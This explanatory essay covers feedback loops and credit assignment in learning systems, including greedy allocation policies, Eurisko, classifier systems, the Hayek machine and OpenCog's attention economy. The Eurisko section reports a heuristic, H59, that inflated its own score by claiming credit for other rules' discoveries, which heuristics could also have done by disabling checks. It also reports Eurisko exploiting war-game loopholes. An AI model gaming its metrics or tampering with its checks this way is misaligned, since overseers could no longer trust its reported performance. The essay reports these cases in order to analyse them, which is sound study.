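A greedy policy estimates each site's incident rate and places one unit at a time where it is most likely to find another incident. Yu and colleagues report that this policy found the most incidents and was the fairest in D'Amour and colleagues' evaluation. In Yu and colleagues' own comparison, every policy trained by reinforcement learning earned higher rewards than the greedy one. The greedy policy tended to put all its units on one site after another while incident rates rose elsewhere, so more incidents occurred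 overall and it missed more of them.

With 10 sites instead of 5, the greedy policy failed and average incident rates rose out of control. Under the rules, putting all 6 units on one site lowers its rate by 0.6 per step, while every other site's rate rises by 0.1, so the combined rate falls by 0.2 with 5 sites but rises by 0.3 with 10. Placing one unit at each of 6 of the 10 sites would lower the combined rate by 0.2 per step, as long as none of those 6 sites' rates has reached zero.

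A score that counts only finds can reward this kind of collapse. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 50 incidents occur in one step under one policy, which finds 6 of them, while only 4 occur under another policy, which finds 3. The first policy scores twice as high, even though it misses 44 incidents and the second misses 1. The simulation can penalise misses because its designer knows how many there were, but a deployed system often has no record of them.

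The fairness measure can also mislead. It compares shares of incidents found, so the gap can be small if a policy misses almost everything everywhere. By this measure, the greedy policy remained fairer while collapsing than two of the three policies trained with the main reinforcement learning method. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also tested policies on an attention allocation task, and the one with the best short-term fairness had some of the worst long-term fairness and utility.

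Developers can look for such loops before deployment. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool in which a developer specifies a system, its environment and how decisions might change that environment. The tool simulates many possible histories and ranks design choices and outside factors by their effect on long-term fairness. In a lending example, rejected applicants apply elsewhere, and the extra credit checks lower their scores further. Because the developer supplies these dynamics, the tool can indicate what to monitor but cannot establish that a loop exists in the real world.

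### Models that learn from their own successes

A deployed classifier's log may record whether each answer worked, but not what the correct answer was when it failed. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) simulates this situation using data with known labels. A model trained only on successful answers scored 0.905 with 3,342 labels from 5,000 interactions, while a model trained on full labels scored 0.924 with only 1,800. This suggests that the selection of examples, rather than a shortage of them, lowered the first model's score, since successful answers under-represent the queries on which the old system failed. However, the two models also made different numbers of passes over their data, which could account for some of the difference. A method that also used failures, as evidence about which answers were wrong, did better than one that discarded them.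 It still scored lower than training on full labels, and the gap did not shrink as the log grew.

Holding back part of a log for testing doesn't remove the bias. Srinivasan notes in *ML-fairness-gym* (2020) that a bank's test data may include repayment outcomes only for people who received loans.

A loop can also raise its score by changing the labels that define success. *DDSL* (2026) describes a system that labels the states of financial markets, trains a classifier on those labels and uses the classifier to revise them. Over five rounds, the classifier's macro-F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall, averaged over the classes) rose on all four datasets. Between 76% and 81% of the gain came in the first two rounds. The share of labels that changed from one round to the next fell from 20–22% to 3–5%.

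The rising score means that the classifier and the labels agree more, which could happen whether or not the labels describe the market any better. Selective measurement creates a similar ambiguity, but here the labels aren't limited to items that received attention. Where the loop settles also depends on how much weight the designer gives the classifier's feedback.

### Three explanations for a high score

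A high count can mean that an item is important, that the system looked at it unusually often, or that the counting rule inflated its score. In the following invented log, three places have 120 records each:

| Place | Visits | Records | Records per visit | Distinct incidents per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 120 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Centre | 1,200 | 120 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| South | 400 | 120 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

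North has a high count because it has more incidents. Centre's count is high because officers went there three times as often, and South's is high because three officers filed a record of each incident. Dividing by visits corrects the count for Centre, but South still looks as busy as North until someone counts distinct incidents.

Dividing by visits can mislead if officers go to some places mainly at busy times. A random audit avoids this by using part of the budget to check items at times, with both chosen without regard to the score. If North still yields 0.30 incidents per random visit, feedback does not explain its high count. The number of visits needed depends on how small a difference matters. Distinguishing 0.30 from 0.10 takes about 60 random visits to each place by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Distinguishing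 0.11 from 0.10 takes about 15,000. In the program with 1,000 memories, reserving one of the ten slots for a random memory would audit each low-ranked memory only about once in 1,000 tasks.

*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) measures how much accuracy can be lost by choosing labels at random. Each learning method received 393 labels per stream of images from PACS, an image-recognition benchmark, and used them both to choose which predictor to deploy and to train a new one. Deployed accuracy was 65.91% when the labels came from randomly chosen images and 70.29% when they came from images on which the predictors disagreed. But the new predictor learned about equally well from either set, reaching 73.03% with random labels and 72.98% with targeted ones. A mixed method called PORTAL used about 71 labels for the deployment choice and selected the rest at random. Its deployed accuracy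 was 72.64%, so most of the lost accuracy came from using random labels to choose between predictors, where targeted labels are more informative.

Inverse-probability weighting can test for feedback using the existing log, without extra visits. It requires a record of how likely the system was to look at each item, and that probability must be above zero. A program that always opens the top 10 memories gives the others no chance, so it has no observations of them to reweight. PredPol's usual procedure of sending officers to the areas with the highest predictions has the same problem. Ensign and colleagues avoided it by choosing each patrol's destination at random, in proportion to the predictions. A designer therefore has to build in some randomness from the start.

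Reweighting also amplifies noise. If the system visits a place 1% of the time, each incident found there counts as 100. At an incident rate of 0.10, an equally precise estimate would take about 50 times as many days as it would if the system visited half the time. Reweighting also cannot correct unequal detection. If two places have the same true rate but officers notice twice as large a share of incidents at one of them, the corrected urn would send 67% of visits to the place where they notice more. Random audits by the same officers would repeat the error. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might fail if recorded incidents do not track true crime rates.

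A designer can test whether the counting rule affects the results by recomputing the scores under another reasonable rule and seeing which items drop in the ranking. The same check applies to summed attention weights in transformers, where early tokens can collect more weight because more positions can attend to them. Recounting needs no new observations, but it needs the individual records, and many systems keep only running totals. When the two rules give different results, the designer has to choose the one that fits the goal. For example, three records of one incident are duplicates if the goal is to count incidents, but all three may be useful evidence of how serious it was.

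## How did early learning programs come to reward rules that only looked useful?

Some early learning programs ranked rules by the credit they had collected, and a rule could raise its own credit without becoming more useful. Similarly, police officers who file three records of one incident raise the crime count without any change in crime. The best-known case in a learning program comes from Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University to discover new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb about what to try next).

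### How Eurisko chose what to work on

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program, Eurisko, that kept a record for every concept and heuristic. Each record had named slots, including Worth, a number from 0 to 1000. Broad topics such as games or number theory each had an agenda, a ranked list of tasks like "find some examples of prime palindromes". Eurisko picked a topic, then a task from its agenda, then a heuristic to apply to the task. Other things being equal, it preferred heuristics with higher Worth.

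A task's place on the agenda depended on the reasons that other rules had given for doing it. Before starting the top task, Eurisko checked whether those reasons still held. If the task's rating fell below the second task's, Eurisko put it back in the list and checked the new top task. This corrected ratings that were too high but not ratings that were too low. Lenat considered that safe, because reasons often stop holding but new ones rarely appear while the program is choosing.

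Eurisko's record for an energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had two scores, both starting at 500. Worth represented how useful the gun was on a ship, and MyWorth represented how useful the record had been to Eurisko's own work. Eurisko spent some time looking for analogies between the gun and other weapons, found little, and cut MyWorth to 400. After simulated battles showed that ships with enough armour were immune to energy guns, Worth fell to 100.

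The lower Worth was correct, but Eurisko's credit assignment picked the wrong cause. It produced the heuristic that a weapon that cannot hit at all at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was good advice, although range was not the main problem with energy guns.

### The rule that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not see why at first, but after monitoring it closely, he found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

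Credit for discoveries is a reasonable proxy for a rule's usefulness as long as only the rules that made a discovery are credited with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of Eurisko's heuristics find four valuable conjectures each, and a sixth, H59, adds its name to the credits for all 20. H59 then has five times as many credited discoveries as any of the others. If Lenat deleted H59, Eurisko would still find all 20, so a score based on counterfactual contribution would give H59 zero.

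Eurisko made new heuristics by modifying old ones and favoured those with high Worth, so a modification that happened to write to the credit records had an advantage. Lenat doesn't mention Goodhart's law, but of the four mechanisms Manheim and Garrabrant describe, causal Goodhart most closely fits H59, because H59 acted directly on the metric.

Lenat found this kind of manipulation particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code. If he had added a check to remove undeserved names from the list, a heuristic could have disabled the check and kept its inflated score. His solution was a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not change.

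Lenat represented Eurisko's control procedure in the same form as its other concepts so that the program could improve it. This also made it easier for the program to explain what it was doing and to detect infinite loops, but its attempts to rewrite its control code always introduced bugs. The protected layer could stop heuristics from altering the code inside it, but it could not make Worth a better measure of usefulness, so a heuristic could still earn credit for results that only looked valuable.

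Another faulty heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should eliminate them. This heuristic happened to be one of the first that Eurisko eliminated, which ended the problem, but no safeguard had ensured that it would be.

### How good was Eurisko's record?

The evidence for H59 is Lenat's own one-paragraph account, which includes neither the rule's code nor a log of its behaviour. The account is plausible because he describes exactly how the rule gained its score and reports it as a fault in his own program. But it is an anecdote about one rule, so it doesn't show how often Eurisko produced others like it.

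Eurisko's most famous success also depended heavily on Lenat. It designed fleets for *Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on spaceships, and won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. The program ran for about 1,300 hours on this task, and roughly every 12 hours Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. We therefore can't tell from the tournaments how well Worth would have guided the program without his corrections.

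Many of the winning ideas exploited loopholes in the game. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 and had no effect. Lenat acknowledges that such discoveries have little to do with real naval design. They served the goal of winning the tournament, but they would have been failures if the goal had been to design better warships.

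In mathematics, Eurisko evaluated about 1,000 new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting, and people who later inspected those 200 agreed. Yet Lenat reports that it found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, possibly because people had already explored those fields thoroughly.

Baum and Durdanovic's *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000) lists Eurisko among the systems that do not enforce property rights between their parts, and says that such systems evolve complex behaviour but not accurate credit assignment. H59 fits this description, since nothing stopped it from claiming credit for another rule's work. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* asks where the meaning of the discovered concepts "really resides", and stresses how much depends on how a program represents its knowledge. AM, Eurisko's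 predecessor, made mathematical discoveries by altering short pieces of code in the language Lisp. Lenat had already concluded that this worked largely because Lisp is so closely related to mathematics. If so, Lisp deserves some of the credit that an observer would give to AM's heuristics.

### The bucket brigade

Eurisko gave credit for discoveries, whereas John Holland's classifier systems addressed how to reward a rule that contributes several steps before the success. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber) briefly describes how these systems work.

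Each rule, or classifier, has a message and a condition, which is a pattern of 0s, 1s and "don't care" symbols. When the condition matches a message on a shared list, the rule makes a bid based on its strength, a number that records what it has received in the past. The highest bidders post their own messages, some of which cause actions in the outside world. They give the amount they bid to the rules that were active one step earlier and set up the conditions for them. Rules that are active when the system succeeds receive a reward from outside. Holland called this the bucket brigade, because strength passes back from rule to rule like buckets along a line of people fighting a fire.

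In an invented example, rule A sets up rule B, which sets up rule C, whose action brings a reward of 100. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength, which goes to the rule that acted before it. No rule acted before A, so its bid leaves the system. In the first run, each rule bids 10, A and B each get 10 back, and C gets 100. In the second run, C bids 19, so B has a net gain of 9. A has its first net gain in the third run, when B bids 10.9.

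| Strength | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 run | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| After 2 runs | 100 | 109 | 271 |
| After 3 runs | 100.9 | 125.2 | 343.9 |
| Long run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the long run, every rule bids 100 and receives 100, so A's strength reflects a reward that it never collects directly. But the earlier a rule comes in the chain, the longer it takes to gain strength. C passes 500 after 6 runs, B after 15 and A after 25. A longer chain would take longer, and during that time a useful early rule looks almost worthless.

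A useless rule can also gain credit by being active when the payoff arrives. Suppose a fourth rule, D, posts a message that has no effect at the same time as C posts its own. If the payoff adds 100 to every active rule, D's strength also rises to 1,000. If the active rules share the 100 equally, C and D each end up at 500. Baum and Durdanovic call this a tragedy of the commons, because any rule can gain this way, even if its action makes the system perform worse. D gains in the same way as H59 did, but without tampering with any code.

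Kwee and colleagues note that Holland's system also has no law of credit conservation, so it can create money from nothing, which may cause inflation. A rule's strength then depends partly on how much new money happened to reach it. According to Baum and Durdanovic, chains of more than a few rules have rarely stayed stable in classifier systems.

### Rules that are right only some of the time

Even if the system pays every rule correctly, average payoff can favour a bad rule. Suppose a robot meets red and blue signs equally often. At a red sign, turning left earns 1,000. At a blue sign, turning right earns 100. The wrong turn earns nothing. The system credits every matching rule that recommended the chosen turn, and it follows the rule with the highest average payoff:

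| Rule | Average payoff | Typical error if it predicts that average |
|---|---|---|
| At a red sign, turn left | 1,000 | 0 |
| At any sign, turn left | 500 | 500 |
| At a blue sign, turn right | 100 | 0 |

At a blue sign, the rule for any sign beats the correct rule by 500 to 100 because its average includes its high earnings at red signs. The robot turns left and earns nothing. It averages 500 per sign, when it could average 550. More experience won't help, because all the averages are already correct.

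This can happen only because the two signs carry different rewards. If a right turn at a blue sign also earned 1,000, no rule that sometimes turned the wrong way could earn more on average. Unequal rewards are common when a task has several steps. In the three-rule chain, C's strength is 522 after 6 runs, while A's is only 114, although both rules are equally necessary.

The problem gets worse when the system also uses strength to decide which rules to keep. Classifier systems create new rules with a genetic algorithm, which copies and varies the rules with the highest fitness. If fitness is strength, the rule that applies to any sign leaves more copies than the correct rule for blue signs, which may disappear. Designers tried giving more specific rules an advantage in the bidding, but these systems tended to have rules that were too general early in training and too specific later.

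Stewart Wilson changed the definition of fitness in 1995. In XCS, which he introduced in *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy*, each rule predicts its payoff, and its fitness depends on how accurate the prediction is. The rule for any sign predicts 500 but receives either 1,000 or 0, so its fitness is low. The rule for blue signs predicts 100 and receives 100, so its fitness is high despite its small payoff. Predicted payoff still guides the choice of action, but it no longer determines which rules survive.

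XCS also runs the genetic algorithm separately within each set of rules that match the same situation, so rules for blue signs don't compete with rules that apply only to red ones. Among equally accurate rules, the more general ones match more situations and so have more chances to reproduce. Wilson found that XCS tends to evolve rules that are as general as possible while remaining accurate.

XCS seems to adapt and generalise better than systems based on strength, and *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* attributes the difference to "strong overgeneral" and "fit overgeneral" rules. In the example, the rule for any sign is strong because it outbids a correct rule, and fit because it leaves more copies. The paper calls strong overgeneral rules the Achilles' heel of systems based on strength. Its analysis is qualitative because it simplifies classifier systems drastically.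 It can identify when such rules are possible, but it can't predict how often they will take over a real system.

Judging rules by accuracy also has drawbacks. A rule that turns left at blue signs and correctly predicts a payoff of 0 is perfectly accurate, so XCS keeps it. Keeping such rules gives the system a complete map of the payoff for each action in each situation, but it also uses memory on actions the system should never take. A rule's accuracy can also be low for reasons unrelated to its quality. If a right turn at a blue sign had a payoff of 200 half the time and 0 otherwise, the best rule for blue signs would be off by 100 every time, making it less accurate than the useless rule that turns left and predicts 0. Accuracy is therefore still a proxy, though XCS did well enough to revive interest in classifier systems, which people have since used for practical tasks such as data mining.

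### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum tried to correct the payments themselves with the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek and introduced in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996). It consists of many small programs, called agents, that buy and sell the right to act. Baum intended an agent's price to estimate the future reward from using it, so that the system could choose the highest bidder.

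In the version that Baum and Durdanovic describe, each agent has a program and an amount of wealth. At every step, each agent simulates its own actions and estimates the value of the resulting situation. Its bid is this estimate or its wealth, whichever is lower. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, takes its actions, and then receives any reward from the world plus the next winning bid. Suppose three agents act in turn with bids *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃, and the last one receives a reward *R*. Their combined profit is

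(*b*₂ − *b*₁) + (*b*₃ − *b*₂) + (*R* − *b*₃) = *R* − *b*₁.

The payments between agents cancel out, so together they can't earn more than the reward from the world. If three agents bid 70, 80 and 90 in turn and the reward is 100, each earns 10. A useless agent that tries to enter before the third one has to bid more than 90, say 91, for a world it won't improve. If it then sells to the third agent for 90, it loses 1. If it keeps outbidding the third agent, it never earns the reward and loses all 91. In the classifier system, this kind of agent could profit just by being active at the right time.

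Baum and Durdanovic base the design on three conditions: some agent owns everything, all transactions are voluntary, and money is conserved when agents trade. The owner of the world can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because it would be paying itself. If all the agents accept only profitable transactions, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the world pays the system. The agents start as random programs and make many bad transactions, but those that do so lose their money and the system removes them. (OpenCog, a later AI system, also uses an internal currency, to decide which items in its memory to process.)

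Wealth also determines which agents reproduce. An agent whose wealth exceeds ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself, gives it that starting capital, and receives a tenth of the copy's later profits plus a small fixed sum. In Eurisko, H59 could add its name to a discovery without taking anything from other heuristics, but under Hayek's rules each payment to a supposed discoverer would have to come from another agent's profit or from the world.

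#### What happened without the rules

Baum and Durdanovic also ran versions that broke their conditions. When money could enter the system in other ways, for example when new agents brought it from outside, the agents learned to exploit this and stopped cooperating on the task. Programming errors had the same effect more than once. Money could also leave too quickly, because each agent paid a small tax on the computing it used. If the tax was too high, the economy collapsed until the agents were essentially random.

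To test property rights, they chose each winner at random, with a probability proportional to its bid, as some researchers had proposed for classifier systems. If two agents bid 90 and 10, the lower bidder wins a tenth of the time, so an agent that paid 80 and did useful work sometimes has to sell for 10. With this change, the system never solved problems of more than six blocks in the test described below. This is their clearest result, because the rest of the system stayed the same. They report the effects of creating money only in general terms.

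These conditions protect the credit that agents pass to one another, but they don't ensure that the external reward is a good one. A Hayek machine that earned money by winning Lenat's war game would have paid its agents for exploiting the same crew loophole.

#### Results in Blocks World

The main test was Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The system must move blocks among the last three stacks, one at a time, until the second stack matches the first, and then declare that it has finished. It receives no reward for partial progress, so copying a stack of 200 blocks can require hundreds of agents to act in sequence before the system earns any money.

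Hayek solved nearly all problems with stacks of 100 blocks. Its best run solved almost 90% of problems with 200 blocks in three colours, after about a week of training on a 450 MHz computer. A neural network trained by a standard reinforcement learning method solved problems with up to about 8 blocks, and genetic programming, which evolves whole programs, solved problems with up to only 4 or 5. The competing methods had an easier version of the task, because they didn't have to detect when they had finished. But Baum and Durdanovic ran these comparisons themselves, and specialists in the other methods might have obtained better results.

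Hayek also had help in its best runs. Baum and Durdanovic gave the agents a function called NumCorrect, which counts how many blocks at the bottom of the second stack are already right. Most agents learned to bid roughly

*A* × NumCorrect + *B*,

where *A* and *B* are nearly constant for each agent. NumCorrect is a proxy for progress, and used alone it would undervalue the work of clearing away blocks that are in the wrong place. A few agents specialised in this work. They had a positive *B*, so they could win an auction while NumCorrect was low and all the other bids were small.

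Without NumCorrect, Hayek learned an approximation of it and solved problems of about 50 blocks. When Baum and Durdanovic added an instruction that chose randomly between two pieces of code, Hayek learned the exact function. But computing it this way was so slow that after a week the system could reliably solve problems of only 20 blocks. Both results are well above those of the competing methods, which had NumCorrect in their best runs.

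Baum and Durdanovic also tried rewarding agents for creating good agents. This system did 30–50% better than a control that replaced the newly created agents with mutated ones. But the extra computation cancelled out the gain, so the system did no better than the simpler design.

The prices also limit the system even when no agent cheats. An agent makes money only if the next bid or the world's reward is higher than what it paid, so bids have to rise, on average, along a chain. A programmer could write a correct set of rules in which an urgent rule with a high bid comes before a routine one with a low bid, but in this economy the urgent rule would go bankrupt. Baum's first Hayek machine could solve large Blocks World problems only when rewarded for partial progress, which Baum and Durdanovic blame on this limit.

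#### Can others reproduce it?

Kwee and colleagues had difficulty reproducing Hayek4, a later version that uses a different programming language for its agents, and wrote that making it stable "still seems to remain an art". When they supplied five rules that Baum and Durdanovic had published as a general solution, the system reached stacks of 20 blocks within 800 problems and 30 within 1,000. When it had to find its own rules, it typically stopped improving at 5 blocks.

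Adding new agents to the working system also slowed its progress, probably because the bidding scheme let newcomers win every auction, even against rules that already worked. Kwee and colleagues changed several details, including the size of the rewards and the number of rules per agent, so their result doesn't refute the original one, but it does suggest that conserved money and property rights are not enough to make such a system learn reliably.

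*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes how the idea later developed. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already imposed conservation of credit before Baum added stricter property rights. A more recent version uses Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Its designers proved that a Nash equilibrium of this market, where no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone, produces the best possible policy for the whole system. They did not establish whether a population of learning agents will reach that equilibrium.

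Researchers have recently applied the same approach to language models. *Economy of Minds*, by Qi, Qu and colleagues, describes AI agents that bid for control, pay one another and evolve through selection, without a central coordinating program. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* lists mathematics, finance, scientific research and hardware design among the approach's applications.

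## How does OpenCog's attention economy assign importance, and does it work?

Money enters the Hayek machine when the system receives an outside reward for finishing a task. OpenCog, an open-source project that aims to build human-level AI, also pays the items in its memory in an internal currency, but it pays them sooner, when another part of the program rates them as valuable. *Economic Attention Networks* (Ikle’, Pitt and colleagues, 2009) sets out the equations for this payment system, usually called ECAN.

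OpenCog stores knowledge as a network of nodes and links, which are both called Atoms. One Atom might be the concept "smoker" and another the statement that Anna smokes. Every Atom has two scores. Short-term importance (STI) represents how urgent the Atom is now and guides how OpenCog allocates processor time. Long-term importance (LTI) represents how valuable it is to keep the Atom in memory, and a separate process deletes Atoms whose LTI is too low. A low STI and a high LTI mark an Atom as irrelevant today but worth keeping. The program with 1,000 memories couldn't make this distinction because it had only one score for each memory.

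The Atoms with the highest STI form the attentional focus, OpenCog's working memory. Other parts of the program, such as its logical reasoner, can prioritize Atoms in the focus.

### One round of payments

When a component finds an Atom valuable, it sends the Atom some stimulus, and a central bank converts the stimulus into wages. Atoms also pay rent to the bank. If *s*ᵢ is the STI of Atom *i*, then

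new *s*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ − rentᵢ + wagesᵢ.

Ikle’ and colleagues give the wage equation for a memory test in which *k* of the *n* Atoms receive stimulus. Write W for the wage rate multiplied by the stimulus. Then

wagesᵢ = W/*k* for an Atom that received stimulus, and W/(*n* − *k*) for one that did not.

The Atoms without stimulus therefore share a fund as large as the one for stimulated Atoms. This hardly matters in a big network. If 10 of 10,000 Atoms are stimulated, each of the other 9,990 gets about a thousandth of a stimulated Atom's wage.

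Rent rises with STI, but slowly. If R is the rent rate and *s*max is the highest recent STI, an Atom with positive STI pays

rentᵢ = R × max(0, ln(20*s*ᵢ/*s*max)/2).

OpenCog deducts no rent from an Atom whose short-term importance (STI) is zero, negative, or no more than a twentieth of the highest recent STI.

ECAN then updates the Hebbian links, which record how strongly two Atoms tend to be in the focus together. (The name comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together.) For two Atoms with positive STI,

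conj = (*s*ᵢ/*s*max) × (*s*ⱼ/*s*max)

new *c*ᵢⱼ = D × conj + (1 − conj) × *c*ᵢⱼ,

where *c*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link and D is a fixed parameter. Finally, Atoms in the focus spread some of their STI along their links. A parameter called MaxSpread limits the fraction an Atom can pass on, and stronger links carry more. ECAN measures each Atom's STI from the lowest value in the network before it calculates these transfers, so the lowest Atom has nothing to spread.

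This example uses invented numbers. Atom A is "Anna smokes", B is "Anna has cancer" and C is "Anna owns a bicycle". The reasoner sends stimulus only to A. The settings are W = 16, R = 10, *s*max = 100, D = 0.9 and MaxSpread = 0.2, and an Atom needs an STI of 50 to be in the focus. The link between A and B starts at 0.5, and the other links start at zero.

| STI | A: smokes | B: cancer | C: bicycle |
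|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Rent | −12.4 | −6.9 | −10.4 |
| Wages | +16.0 | +8.0 | +8.0 |
| After rent and wages | 63.6 | 21.1 | 37.6 |
| Spreading | −8.5 | +6.1 | +2.4 |
| End | 55.1 | 27.2 | 40.0 |

B gains the most because it has a strong link to A, even though the reasoner never used B. The designers intend this. If a few Atoms from a useful group help with an inference, spreading should bring in the rest.

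But the bicycle also ends the round with as much STI as it started with. Most of its income is the wage for Atoms without stimulus, which would be tiny in a larger network. The other 2.4 comes from a new link to A of strength 0.22, which ECAN created because both Atoms had fairly high STI at the same time.

Spreading only moves STI between Atoms, while wages and rent move it between Atoms and the bank, so the total in the system stays constant unless the controller changes it. If the Atoms' combined funds drift too far from a target range, ECAN can adjust the rent rate and charge every Atom the same tax.

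### What the payments measure

Goertzel (2021), in *Patterns of Cognition*, describes an ideal version that would treat each transfer of STI from one Atom to another as a decision, rewarded by the benefit to the whole system that those two Atoms caused soon afterwards. Dynamic programming, which finds the best sequence of decisions by working out what each could lead to, would then give the best allocation. Goertzel says this would be "insanely expensive" and calls the spreading that OpenCog uses a "crude but cheap approximation of the attention allocation path that dynamic programming would give".

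Even the ideal version must assume that the credit for a chain of causes equals the sum of the credit for its parts. This assumption is hard to satisfy when Atoms duplicate each other, for example when two Atoms are memories of the same fault.

The practical version relies on two proxies. The first is use, which stands in for usefulness. *Economic Attention Allocation*, an OpenCog design note by ferrouswheel, says that Atoms earn wages when the system uses them in tasks that lead it to its goals. The second is increased confidence, which stands in for whether a use helped. Ikle’ and colleagues propose to reward the Atoms in a step of reasoning according to how much the step raised the confidence of Atoms in memory. A step that raises confidence in a conclusion about Anna's bicycle therefore gets the same reward as one that adds as much confidence to a conclusion about her health, whatever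 the system is trying to find out.

ECAN also treats being active together as a sign of relevance. The link equation can be rewritten as

new *c*ᵢⱼ = *c*ᵢⱼ + conj × (D − *c*ᵢⱼ),

so as long as both Atoms have positive STI, a link weaker than D can only get stronger. Its speed depends on how much STI the two Atoms have, and nothing in the equation asks whether one helps with the other. In the example, suppose that the three Atoms return to the same STI after rent and wages in every round. The link from smoking to the bicycle would then overtake the link from smoking to cancer in the seventh round (0.77 against 0.75), despite starting at zero, because the bicycle has the higher STI.

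Ikle’ and colleagues were also experimenting with a different link rule, by Amos Storkey. The documentation for iCog Labs' *metta-attention*, a newer version of ECAN, describes a stricter idea of relevance, in which links also record when using one Atom seemed to help cause the use of another, which the product of two STI values can't show.

### How a useless Atom could keep its income

The following behaviour is possible, judging from the 2009 equations, but Ikle’ and colleagues did not report it. Suppose the reasoner needs the Atom "Anna is a person" as a premise for almost every inference about Anna and sends it stimulus each time. The Atom is true and constantly in use, but the system gains nothing by paying more attention to it.

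Rent would not remove "Anna is a person", because rent removes Atoms that earn little and this one earns a lot. An Atom at the highest recent STI pays rent of R × ln(20)/2, or about 1.5R. If its STI rises further, *s*max rises too, so its rent stays the same. When ECAN adjusts R, it sets R to the recent wage bill divided by the number of Atoms in the focus, which is roughly the average wage there. Leaving aside spreading and tax, an Atom that earns this average settles at about 37% of the highest recent STI, and one that earns more than 1.5 times the average never pays more in rent than it earns.

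An Atom in the focus loses some of this income through spreading, which shares its STI with its neighbours. But an Atom that is always in the focus also builds links to whatever else is active, and those Atoms spread some of their own STI back to it. MaxSpread limits these transfers in both directions. As in the Hayek machine, conservation prevents the Atom from creating STI, but the bank will keep giving it STI as long as the reasoner keeps sending stimulus.

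Rent works much better against an Atom that was once useful and no longer gets used, because STI can fall, unlike a running count of uses. With R = 10 and *s*max held at 100, an Atom that starts at 100 and loses all its income drops to about 45 in four rounds.

Useful Atoms that the system has overlooked are harder to recover. The reasoner can't send stimulus to an Atom it never tries, so ECAN also has the problem of selective measurement. Spreading can raise such an Atom's STI if it already has a strong link to an active Atom. Otherwise, its low STI keeps conj close to zero, and the link barely grows. The same kind of equations update LTI, so a rarely used Atom can lose LTI too. If OpenCog then deletes the Atom, no later success can restore its score.

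### Does it store memories?

Ikle' and colleagues tested ECAN as an associative memory, which recovers a stored pattern from a damaged version. They imprinted patterns by stimulating groups of Atoms, then supplied noisy versions as cues. They compared ECAN with a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores patterns in the strengths of its connections.

They report that ECAN could store about as many patterns as a Hopfield network with the same numbers of nodes and links, but only if they tuned ECAN so that each pattern fitted into the attentional focus. They give no figures. The Hopfield network is an established baseline, but the comparison tested recall, and a system can recall patterns perfectly and still attend to the wrong ones.

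The paper also offers a proof that, for suitable settings, STI values converge to a fixed point. The proof tracks one Atom's STI through rent, wages and the function that controls whether it spreads. It leaves out the links that determine where the STI goes, so it gives little indication of which Atoms end up with the highest STI.

A second version of ECAN aims for stability more directly. It adds welfare payments for Atoms that pay out more than they receive, and taxes on those that receive more than they pay out. With the right settings, it should approach a state in which no Atom makes a profit or a loss. That would help a memory hold a pattern steady, but the welfare payments are a drawback for allocating attention, because an Atom can qualify by running a deficit, whether or not it is useful. Ikle’ and colleagues note that this kind of convergence is not always desirable.

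### Does it help with reasoning?

In *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*, Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues (2014) combined ECAN with Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), OpenCog's system for reasoning with uncertain statements. They used two standard problems from research on Markov logic networks, another method for uncertain reasoning.

The smaller problem, called "smokes", is to estimate how likely each person in a group of friends is to get cancer. PLN estimated 0.62 for Edward, 0.50 for Anna, and 0.45 each for Bob and Frank. A Markov logic network had given them 0.75, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.45, so the two methods ranked them in nearly the same order. The larger problem is to sort research papers into categories by their authors and citations. The full version has about 430,000 pieces of evidence, and a reduced version has 1,000.

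PLN could handle these problems adequately, but Harrigan and colleagues found that ECAN offered "little added value". They call their results "more educational than successful" and publish no measurements of ECAN's effect, so readers can't tell whether it made a small difference or none. They think ECAN added little because the problems contained too little irrelevant information. An attention system can't save much work if nearly everything in memory matters. They predicted that ECAN would help if the problems included many more irrelevant facts.

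Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016) tested this prediction in *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation* by adding M random smokers, each with five random associates, to the smokes problem. The statements that these people smoked had a strength of 0.2, and the friendships between them had a strength of 0.85.

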